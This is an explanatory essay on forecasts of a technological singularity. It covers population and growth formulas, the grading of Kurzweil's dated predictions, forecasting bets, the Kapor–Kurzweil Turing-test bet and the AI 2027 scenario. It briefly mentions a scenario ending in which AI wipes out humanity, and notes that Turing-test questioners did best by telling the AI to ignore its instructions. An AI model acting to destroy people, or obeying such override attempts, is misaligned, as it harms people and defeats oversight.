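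Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, used 206 population figures to study the growth rate directly, which is a more sensitive test than comparing totals. They found that the 1960 formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that the pattern then reversed and has stayed reversed for six decades. They suggest that general constraints on growing systems might also keep AI from reaching a singularity. But population growth slowed because people had fewer children, and AI developers will not necessarily lose interest in building computers as the number of computers grows.

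### Why population growth used to accelerate

The economist Michael Kremer offered a better explanation of the hyperbola than coalitions against nature. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (Korotayev and Malkov, 2012) presents his model in two parts. Technology limits how many people the earth can support, an idea that goes back to Thomas Malthus, and each person has the same small chance of inventing something. If the population is ten times as large, its technology must be about ten times as productive, and it also has ten times as many inventors. It therefore adds to both its technology and its numbers a hundred times as fast, which is why the equation contains *N*².

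One objection is that for most of history there was no single world population. People in Tasmania could not use an invention from China. Korotayev and Malkov reply that most people lived in a connected belt across Eurasia and North Africa, where crops, wheels and ironworking spread over centuries, and that isolated groups were too small to affect the total.

They also point out that with figures for economic output, von Foerster could have predicted a second doomsday. World output from the year 1 to 1973 fits a curve that reaches infinity on Saturday 23 July 2005. For 2000, the curve gives about 560 trillion dollars at 1990 prices, roughly fifteen times the real figure.

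They compared two kinds of curve, one with (*t*₀ − *t*) in the denominator and one with (*t*₀ − *t*)², where *t*₀ is the date on which the curve goes to infinity.

| Data, years 1 to 1973 | Denominator | Variation accounted for | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | (*t*₀ − *t*) | 99.91% | 2014 |
| Population | (*t*₀ − *t*)² | 99.63% | 2065 |
| World output | (*t*₀ − *t*) | 99.56% | 1987 |
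| World output | (*t*₀ − *t*)² | 99.86% | 2006 |

All four curves account for more than 99.5 per cent of the variation, yet the two dates for population are 51 years apart. A high percentage is easy to get here because both series were low for most of two thousand years and rose steeply at the end, so any curve with that shape will fit well. Ending the series in 1973 also helps, because growth changed soon afterwards.

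Kremer's explanation also shows why the acceleration stopped. It assumes that people have more children as they get richer. When people became much richer, they had fewer children, so advances in technology no longer increased the number of inventors as fast as before.

### The curve of historical milestones

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers far more than population. One of his best-known charts shows the gaps between great events shrinking from billions of years to a few decades. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled the data in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), combining more than a dozen lists of turning points into 28 milestones. The first was the Big Bang, and the last, which he dated to around 1995, was the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

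Modis needed a number for each milestone. He reasoned that an event is important if it changes a lot or if nothing surpasses it for a long time, so he defined importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which means that if the next milestone comes in half the time, the change must have been twice as great.

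He fitted two curves to the results. One was an exponential, in which each milestone brings a fixed multiple of the change brought by the previous one. On this curve, the next milestones were due in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Because the curve grows per milestone rather than per year, it can reach infinity on a particular date, which an ordinary exponential can't. If the change roughly doubles each time, the gaps between milestones roughly halve, and infinitely many milestones arrive soon after 2021.

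A logistic curve is S-shaped. It starts like an exponential, then levels off as it approaches a ceiling. The logistic curve put the next milestone in 2033, 38 years after the last, with longer gaps after that. Modis preferred it and concluded that change was then as fast as it would ever be.

Exponential and logistic curves are hard to tell apart before the logistic starts to level off. When a logistic has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is only 11 per cent higher. At half the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Modis's data are much too rough to show a difference of 11 per cent, because they depend on judgements such as whether to count writing and the wheel as one milestone or two.

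Taken literally, the exponential has failed, because there have not been infinitely many turning points since 2021. Its individual dates are harder to score because Modis gave no rule for recognising a milestone, and a determined supporter could find something for each date, such as the pandemic and the new vaccines for 2020. Many people would now call the AI systems of the 2020s a milestone. These systems arrived well after the exponential's first date and about a decade before the logistic's, but supporters of either curve could claim them by adjusting the milestone's date or importance.

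More basically, the acceleration may be an illusion. Modis himself suggested it might be an effect of memory, because people know more about recent events and rate them more highly, and this could produce the whole pattern. If important events have always happened at a steady rate, and a historian's chance of listing one is inversely proportional to its age, the historian will list as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago or from 10,000 to 100,000 years ago. The gaps between listed events will then shrink steadily towards the present, whatever the date of the list.

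Kurzweil tried to answer the charge of selective evidence by plotting fifteen lists of milestones together. That deals with one compiler's tastes, but nearly all the compilers wrote in the twentieth century and share a point of view. A better check would use milestones from encyclopaedias published in 1850. If the gaps between those milestones shrink towards 1850, people's better memory of recent events explains a good part of the curve. If the gaps are still wide in 1850, the acceleration is more likely to be real.

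### Nordhaus's tests

Economic statistics avoid some of these problems, because statisticians do not decide which years were important. The economist William Nordhaus used them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which defines a singularity as the point at which economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year, so that output doubles in less than four years. The world economy has never grown nearly that fast, but the rate is finite, and anyone could check for it in national accounts.

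Nordhaus asked what else should already be happening if computing were going to cause such growth, rather than extrapolating output itself. The answer depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs. If firms can always use more computers instead of more workers, a shortage of workers cannot limit output, which can grow as fast as computing does. If they need some of both, workers become the bottleneck, and cheaper computers help less and less. The threshold in his model is an elasticity of substitution of 1. Above it, when computers get cheaper, firms switch to them so heavily that computers' share of total costs rises, while below it that share falls.

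One test is whether the products that improve fastest take a growing share of consumer spending, as they would have to for consumers to bring about a singularity. Nordhaus found that in general they do not. If the price of computing halves and people buy more of it, but less than twice as much, they spend less on it overall. Growth then depends increasingly on whatever they buy instead, such as health care, where productivity improves slowly.

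On the production side, he expected that if a singularity were near, productivity growth would speed up and the stock of capital would rise faster and faster relative to output. Neither was happening, and productivity growth in the United States had slowed since the mid-2000s. He also expected owners of capital to receive a growing share of income, approaching all of it, and computers and software to make up a growing share of capital. Both shares were rising, but at that pace a singularity was still about a century or more away. He concluded that it was not near.

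These are good tests because they name observations in advance and would give different results if the theory were true. They are less good at giving early warning, because extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes that it won't accelerate, which is the point in dispute. A straight-line projection from 1750 would have given little hint of the world's population in 1950. Nordhaus's data also end before the surge of investment in AI in the 2020s. Economists can repeat the tests, though, because statistical agencies publish the same series every year. A sceptic would find it hard to explain away a sharp rise in capital's share of income together with faster productivity growth.

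### Roodman's model of long-run output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. As in the older formulas, growth can speed up as the economy gets larger. But Roodman added chance, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions push the economy off its path and have lasting effects. His model therefore gives a range of dates for infinite output, with probabilities attached and a median of 2047.

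Including chance improves the model because it shows how surprising each period is, given the earlier ones. Recent decades are surprising because growth has been slower than the model predicts, just as population growth fell behind the 1960 formula. The shortfall could be a run of bad luck, after which acceleration should resume, or a sign that the old process has ended. The model can't be used to decide between these explanations, because it assumes that the same process operates throughout.

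The earliest data on world output are the weakest. No one recorded output in 10,000 BCE, so scholars estimate it largely by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. For most of the period, the output curve is therefore little more than the population curve, and it provides less independent support than one would expect from a series covering twelve thousand years.

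Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, the modelled economy could grow explosively and then collapse. He also thinks dismissing the result would be a mistake, because it shows that steady growth of a few per cent a year is not the historical norm.

### Could AI restore the old feedback?

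In an essay read aloud on SSC Podcast (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the singularity was on course until about 1960, when people stopped having more children as they got richer, which limited the supply of inventors. He argues that AI could put it back on course, because a rich society that does not want more children may still want more computers. If computers can do research, more wealth would again mean more inventors. Alexander calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

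The new loop could be much faster than the old one. A person takes more than twenty years to grow up and train as a scientist, while an AI system can start work as soon as someone has a computer to run it on. But Kremer's simple model leaves out Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find, so extra researchers might not make the loop accelerate.

Zaccone and colleagues model a physical version, in which humanoid robots help to build more robots. Whether the fleet can sustain itself depends on how many robots each one helps to produce before it wears out. A robot that lasts ten years and accounts for 0.08 new robots a year leaves 0.8 successors, so the fleet will shrink unless people keep building more. At 0.12 a year it leaves 1.2, and the fleet can grow by itself. In the model, the number of successors per robot can rise as the fleet gets larger, which produces faster-than-exponential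 growth. Nobody has data on what that number would be, and Zaccone and colleagues say that their most extreme case, in which robots equal people in number by 2050, is not a forecast.

This may be a new hypothesis, but it shows some signs of being an attempt to rescue the old one. The original prediction failed, and the new version keeps the infinity but includes an explanation for the delay and a later date. Dorothy Martin's followers were also given an explanation when the flood she had predicted did not come.

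The explanation is much better than theirs, however, because it rests on the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer, which demographers had measured for other reasons. It also makes predictions that the population theory did not. Research should speed up in fields where AI can do most of the work, even if the number of human scientists stays the same, and economic growth should follow. If AI came to do most research and neither happened for a decade or two, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. It is a new hypothesis as long as its supporters accept tests like these.

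They can't rely on all the old evidence, though. Two thousand years of population figures give some support to the idea that more minds produce more inventions, but they don't show whether software can replace those minds, or whether laboratories, factories and power stations could keep up. And since the 2026 date came from the growth of the human population, its formula doesn't help to date a singularity caused by machines.

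### What the infinity means

Physicists regularly meet infinities like this. Yakovenko gives the example of certain crystals whose response to an electric field rises as they approach a critical temperature. In a simple formula, the response becomes infinite at that temperature. In the laboratory, it becomes very large and then levels off, because a factor left out of the formula has started to matter. The formula is still useful because it shows roughly at what temperature the crystal's behaviour will change.

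An infinity in a growth formula likewise marks a date by which the formula must have stopped working, not an event that could happen on that date. The population might level off, shrink or crash, and the 1960 formula can't be used to predict which. Korotayev and Malkov think von Foerster's real message was that a pattern lasting many centuries was about to end. If so, he was right, since it ended within about a decade.

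The testable parts of such a forecast are the finite values it gives for earlier years. Von Foerster's formula implied a population of 6.9 billion in 2000 and 9.8 billion in 2008, and anyone could have compared those figures with a census long before Friday 13 November 2026, when the formula has population becoming infinite. People who now expect infinite output in 2047 could likewise say how large they expect the world economy to be in 2030 and 2035.

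## How Kurzweil's dated predictions have scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and two of those years have passed. Few futurists have put so many dated claims in print. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of its five case studies.

The lists cover computers, schools, roads, medicine and much else. None of these predictions is about the singularity, but Kurzweil based them on the law of accelerating returns, which he later used to date the singularity to 2045, so they are the closest thing to a test of his method.

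### Two rounds of scoring by volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, who had tested the Maes–Garreau law with Sotala, organised the largest assessments. For the 2009 predictions, he divided the book's text into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online. Nine people made 531 judgements, about three per statement, on a five-point scale from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". His instructions, published in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), allowed Kurzweil two extra years but no benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. Trivial and daring predictions carried equal weight, but a prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it well enough to profit from it.

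A second group, from a volunteering website called Youtopia, graded the same list more harshly. Their task was slightly different, because they could choose which statements to assess and Armstrong had not told them to judge each statement on its own.

For 2019, 34 assessors made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, and most assessed the whole list. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just closed schools and offices. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the verdicts as 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false.

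| Predictions and assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019, Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

A forecaster who overestimates a growth rate should do worse over twenty years than over ten. If someone expects computers to double in power every year but the doubling really takes eighteen months, the forecast will be about 10 times too high after ten years and about 100 times too high after twenty.

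### What the misses have in common

The 2019 assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all about virtual reality, and marked all five false. Kurzweil expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so good that people could not tell whether someone was really in the room. He also expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch that people would often prefer for sex, even with a human partner nearby.

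Kurzweil's prediction with the best average score was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The next best, which was more impressive, was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, and that privacy would remain a major political issue because databases would record almost every move a person made.

Many of Kurzweil's failed predictions required new physical technology, and he did better with software. He predicted that computers would run on lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they still ran on silicon. Progress in biology was even slower. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) quotes his prediction that life expectancy would be over one hundred by then and compares it with the American figure of 78.9 years.

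Other misses concerned what people would want. Kurzweil often predicted that most people would use a technology, which is a much stronger claim than that it would exist. His prediction that most teaching and meetings would take place at a distance was still false in 2019, but came true in many places in 2020 because of the pandemic. The necessary software had been available for years, but people had preferred to meet in person, which could not have been predicted from computer prices.

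The outcomes of the virtual reality statements are also linked, so the 105 statements provide far fewer than 105 independent tests. Successes are linked in the same way, since the expectation that chips will improve can be written as one prediction or as twenty about laptops, phones and supercomputers.

### Eighty-six per cent and seven per cent

Kurzweil's own verdict on the 2009 list is far more favourable. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions and classed 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within the next year or two, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Admirers often repeat the 86 per cent score he gets from combining the first two groups, but it includes the 12 predictions that he still only expected to come true.

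Earlier that year, Kurzweil had counted only 108 predictions in the same book and put 102 of them (94 per cent) in the top two groups. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) explains that he was answering Anissimov, the futurist who defended the singularity against the charge of fideism. Anissimov had listed seven predictions that seemed to have failed, and Kurzweil objected that singling out seven was unfair.

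Kurzweil's rulings on his own predictions are very generous. He marked as correct his prediction that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and his evidence included a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He considered this only a few years off because IBM was due to start up a machine that fast in 2012. The miss looks much larger when measured by speed, since by his own account the IBM machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the world's fastest in 2010.

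Kurzweil and at least one other futurist have graded their own forecasts generously. AndyHinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy* rated 66 per cent of a set of 1990s forecasts correct and another 22 per cent essentially correct, for a total of 88 per cent.

Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions from the book himself. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he found five true to some extent, four false and one that could go either way. Starting with no opinion about the true success rate, he calculated from this sample an expected rate of about 54 per cent, with about one chance in a hundred that it was 86 per cent or higher.

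At the other extreme, the programmer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022 and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent (4 correct out of 59), or 7 out of 62 with a few doubtful cases included. Luu counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was true as written. Luu also used a different list, a Wikipedia summary that Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 per cent claim. It covers 2019 and several earlier dates as well as 2009. Luu's figure is lower partly because the grading was stricter and partly because the predictions were harder.

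### One prediction, four scores

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would range in size from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He judged this essentially correct, citing electronic books and the iPod nano, a music player not much larger than a credit card, which some people wore on their clothes. He gave no example of a ring. Luu judged the prediction false because only the book-sized computers existed, and Kurzweil had written "and" instead of "or", so every size had to exist.

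Armstrong's practice of dividing the text suggests two more ways to score it, by treating each size as a separate prediction.

| Scoring rule | Result |
|---|---|
| One prediction, near misses count | 1 out of 1 |
| One prediction, every part must be true | 0 out of 1 |
| Four predictions, judged strictly | 1 out of 4 |
| Four predictions, with the music player accepted as both a card and a pin | 3 out of 4 |

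The facts are the same in each row. Kurzweil's wording doesn't help to choose between the rows, because he did not say how sharp a high-resolution display had to be, or whether a size counted if only one company sold a display that size.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements could change its score in Armstrong's work. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong first graded this as one prediction and marked it false. In the list of 172 it became two statements, and a volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* had marked the first false and the second true. The score rose from 0 to 50 per cent because local roads were still mostly conventional.

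Strict grading can be misleading too. If a forecaster has an 80 per cent chance of being right about each detail, and each prediction contains four independent details, only 41 per cent of the predictions will be entirely true (0.8⁴). Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Under Luu's rule, Luu marked the whole prediction as a failure because genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection, have remained a minor technique. But the part about neural nets may be the best call on the list, since they are now the basis of modern AI and many experts in 1999 would have dismissed the idea.

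Luu also complained that people misread Armstrong's 12 per cent as the share of predictions that were "true", when it is the share of judgements. Only 3 of the 105 statements had an average score that rounds to "true", while 32 had one that rounds to "false". The average is a severe test because a few dissenters can pull a statement's score away from "true". "True" was the most common verdict for 14 statements, or 13 per cent. Kurzweil has many more failures than successes for 2019 by all of these methods.

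### What would count as a good score

A score of 50 per cent is better than chance, because these were not yes-or-no questions. A detailed description of 2019 can be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, so a list of random statements about the future would score close to zero. Armstrong therefore considered even 30 per cent much better than chance. Beating chance shows very little skill, though, because anyone who knows a little about the world can do better than random statements.

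A better comparison would be with what other people expected at the time. Researchers could have shown Kurzweil's list to engineers in 1999 and asked how likely each item was, but nobody did. One reader of Armstrong's results suggested giving some assessors reversed predictions, such as "this technology will not be ubiquitous". If the shares who accept a prediction and its reverse add up to more than 100 per cent, the assessors are too ready to say yes.

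The same difficulty affects an older and more respected list. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts grade them, and about 45 per cent passed. The experts gave high marks to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and low ones to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, says it is hard to tell whether 45 per cent is good without knowing how obvious each item seemed in 1967.

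Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to assess because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but noticed that they gave odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a second, "less likely" list. Those on the first list must therefore have had chances above 83 per cent. If they gave every item 92.5 per cent, their Brier score was about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every item 50 per cent. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his 1999 predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

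Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a review of old predictions to learn whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve any attention. It covered non-fiction predictions by three science-fiction writers, chosen because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports success rates of 44 per cent for Isaac Asimov, 47 per cent for Arthur C. Clarke and 32 per cent for Robert Heinlein on predictions at least thirty years ahead. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

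Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up in favour of the conclusion he wanted. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, though near misses should count as misses. If all 14 of Asimov's excluded predictions were counted as misses, his success rate would drop from 44 to 35 per cent. The graders also gave credit for statements that predicted nothing. For example, they scored a passage as unambiguously right when it only asked questions about what computers might do to professional sport.

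Luu is right about these errors, and they make the exact percentages unreliable. But they don't undermine Karnofsky's more modest point that some people have made specific, unobvious predictions decades ahead and been right. In 1964, for example, Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use the screens of their phones to study documents and read passages from books.

Forecasters can also score well by avoiding risky predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were similarly cautious, such as his prediction of no global economic collapse. This weakens the argument that a low score is acceptable for such a bold forecaster, because the bold predictions on Luu's list were the ones that failed.

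### Early or wrong

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about the direction but too early on the date. He makes the argument himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, using a film he was making in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that he would lose his bet with Kapor in that case, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct. This is a good reply to somebody who expected the wait to last centuries.

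It is less convincing as a general defence, because Kurzweil took up forecasting to get the timing of his inventions right. IEEE Spectrum points out that a business relying on his dates for driverless cars or speech translation could have been in trouble. Timing matters even more to people who hope to stay alive until medicine can stop them ageing.

The defence can be made testable. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, they should be true by 2039. Some improvement would prove little, however, because most of the predictions will stay true once they become true, so their score will tend to rise with time even if the theory behind them is wrong.

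Several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were only a few years early. Some about talking with machines were false or barely true in 2019 but had come true by 2026: people talk to computerised assistants and choose their personalities, some form deep relationships with artificial personalities, and others want to give them rights. Kurzweil also predicted virtual artists in every field of the arts. Luu thought this was not even close in spirit for 2019, but AI systems now produce pictures, songs, stories and films on request.

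Kurzweil overestimated how completely speech would replace the keyboard, as many people type when they use AI. He also expected most purchases to involve a simulated salesperson, but they don't.

Other delays have been much longer. In 1990 Kurzweil expected that by the early 2000s telephones would translate conversations and answering machines would ask callers why they were calling. Luu still found spoken translation comically bad in 2022, but phones now do both, about twenty years late. Kurzweil also thought the law would forbid people to drive unassisted on highways by 2019, but people still do most of the driving. Nanotube computers and fully convincing artificial touch have not arrived, and life expectancy is far below one hundred. No single correction, whether adding ten years or doubling the predicted wait, fits all of these cases.

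### Whether the failures changed the forecasts

These predictions were testable, and many failed. That counts against the charge that Kurzweil's forecasts are too vague to be wrong, though some certainly were that vague. His reaction to the failures looks more like the defence of a belief system. Anissimov, who was sympathetic to him, complained in 2010 that he had never seen Kurzweil plainly admit a mistake. Luu mainly criticises Kurzweil for making new predictions by the same method after the old ones had failed.

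*The Singularity is Nearer* shows little sign that the 2019 results led Kurzweil to revise his timetable. He kept his dates of 2029 and 2045 and still argued from the falling price of computing. However, he moved his date for longevity escape velocity from about 2011, in his 2001 essay, to 2032 in his latest forecast. The earlier date depended on generously rounding up the yearly gain in life expectancy. According to Luu, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when the real figure was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

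Kurzweil's decision to keep his 2029 prediction was reasonable, because it is mainly about software, where his record is best, and machines have become much better at conversation since 2019. He had less reason to keep 2045, the date by which he expects people to have merged with AI. That would require new devices in or on the body and a public that wants to use them, and he has most often been wrong about those two things. If he is ten years early again, the merger will come in 2055, when he would be 107. If it takes twice as long as he expected in 2005, it will come in 2085.

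## How forecasters now make claims about transformative AI checkable

Disputes over Kurzweil's 1999 predictions were often about what the wording meant, which nobody had settled in advance. People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, now often agree on the wording first. They split large claims into smaller ones, write rules for judging each one, say what they expect to see along the way, and assign probabilities or bet money.

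### From a slogan to a question

Splitting a claim into parts shows where people disagree. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan, the economist who had won all his settled bets, expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. They bet only on the size of the change, as Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if something dramatic enough happens in either direction by the end of 2044, and Caplan judges whether it plausibly has.

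Resolution criteria are the written rules for judging a forecast true or false on a given date. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good model. Three people staked $60,000 that real output per person in the United States will grow by at least 15 per cent within one year by the end of 2033, and two others staked $240,000 that it won't. The rules measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery does not count as a boom. If output falls by 10 per cent and then rises by 15 per cent, it is only 3.5 per cent above its old peak. At these odds, the first side can expect to profit if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent.

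Other definitions depend on someone's judgment. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets the threshold for an "Automated Coder" at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This measures usefulness better than an exam score does, but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone has to guess what a company would do.

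Early signs let people check a forecast before its deadline. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but criticizes the prediction as imprecise and lacking intermediate steps. Redwood therefore worked out what progress would have to come first for the prediction to be right, and concluded that it would probably fail. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that also predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

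Forecasters can also say how likely one event is if another happens. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn, who worries about extinction, expects AGI within five years and puts the chance of doom at about 90 per cent if it comes. Separate figures for timing and danger make it possible to see whether someone who gives doom a much lower chance overall disagrees with him about one or both.

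### A ladder of dated questions

The slogan "The Singularity will come by 2045 and we shall live forever" makes claims about machines, society, medicine, particular people ("we") and eternity. One way to turn it into questions follows.

| Deadline | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | Will a computer pass the Kapor–Kurzweil Turing test? | The bet's committee |
| End of 2030 | Will AI make research at a leading AI company at least five times as fast as before 2025? | A report by outside evaluators |
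| End of 2033 | Will US output per person grow by 15 per cent in one year, measured from its previous peak? | National accounts |
| End of 2040 | Will 75-year-olds in some country of over ten million people have as many years left as 70-year-olds there had in 2035? | Official life tables |
| End of 2045 | Will a tenth of adults in such a country have a brain implant connected to AI? | A national survey |
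| End of 2100 | Will 1,000 people born before 1970 still be alive? | Birth and death records |

The 2040 question tests longevity escape velocity. An American aged 70 can now expect about 15 more years, and one aged 75 about 12. If medicine added a year of remaining life expectancy for every year lived, that gap would disappear. The question uses whole populations, so no one can excuse a failed forecast by saying it applied only to diligent patients, but Kurzweil could propose another group in advance.

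Forecasters should give each question its own probability, because medicine might slow ageing without much economic growth, or the economy might boom while people keep dying at the usual ages.

The questions don't test every part of the slogan. Nobody can ever confirm that a person will live forever, because someone who has lived for a thousand years might die the next day. The questions also miss part of what people mean by a singularity, since a tenth of adults might have implants without human life changing beyond recognition. Death records can't show whether an uploaded copy of a dead person is that person.

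### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In 2002, Kapor and Kurzweil bet $20,000 on the 2029 question, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice.

Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules of the bet in *A wager on the Turing test*. Each bettor or his stand-in sits on a three-person committee, and those two choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges and who try to come across as human. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews.

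The computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. If the computer's median rank is 2 and the foils' are 4, 3 and 1, the computer fails even if every judge called it human. Kapor wins unless a computer passes both parts before the end of 2029.

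Even these rules leave gaps. They require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. If it had a 60 per cent chance of passing each trial, it would pass at least one of three about 94 per cent of the time, but all three only 22 per cent of the time. The committee can fill in such details. It may also have to reinterpret the definition of a human judge, which excludes anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by an external computer. Taken literally, that would rule out almost anybody who uses AI at work.

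In 2014 contest organisers announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim this as an early win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he was unimpressed, posted a transcript, and expected many more such dubious claims.

Recent Turing test experiments are much stronger than earlier ones. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), participants chatted simultaneously with a person and an AI system for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time. In fifteen-minute conversations, they chose GPT-5 59 per cent of the time.

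GPT-4.5 did this well only when told to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and with minimal instructions its share fell to 36 per cent. Most games involved small talk, and only about 12 per cent included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The questioners did best when they typed something strange or told the AI to ignore its instructions.

The bet is still open because two hours with a carefully chosen judge is a harder test. Longer conversations may help judges. Among paid online participants, Meta's Llama model won 65 per cent of the five-minute games but 56 per cent of the fifteen-minute ones, though chance could explain the difference. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting hours, or with expert judges, have not yet been done. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*,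 gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance in late 2025. He has a good chance of winning, although three judges who know the usual tricks could still identify the AI.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates software development and then AI research in 2027, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo later said that the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario, so the scenario was never its median forecast.

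AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how quickly events are following the group's own scenario. The scenario predicted that AI's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72 per cent to 85 by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

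Overall, measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 would take 32 months, so the events the scenario set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The group reached 65 per cent by averaging across categories, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 per cent. The group disclosed this and also admitted an error in a graph it had published with the scenario. One measure of coding ability was improving at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve, but only 0.66 times the pace of the original.

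A single speed figure can also hide that a scenario is wrong about more than timing. If every missed prediction is counted as a delay, the scenario can be postponed indefinitely, like Kurzweil's predictions if one always adds ten years. The group's method includes a check for whether events are departing from the scenario altogether, but someone has to decide when that has happened.

The group also said it would watch studies of how much AI speeds up research, company revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and other benchmarks during 2026. In the scenario, the leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year by 2026. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year.

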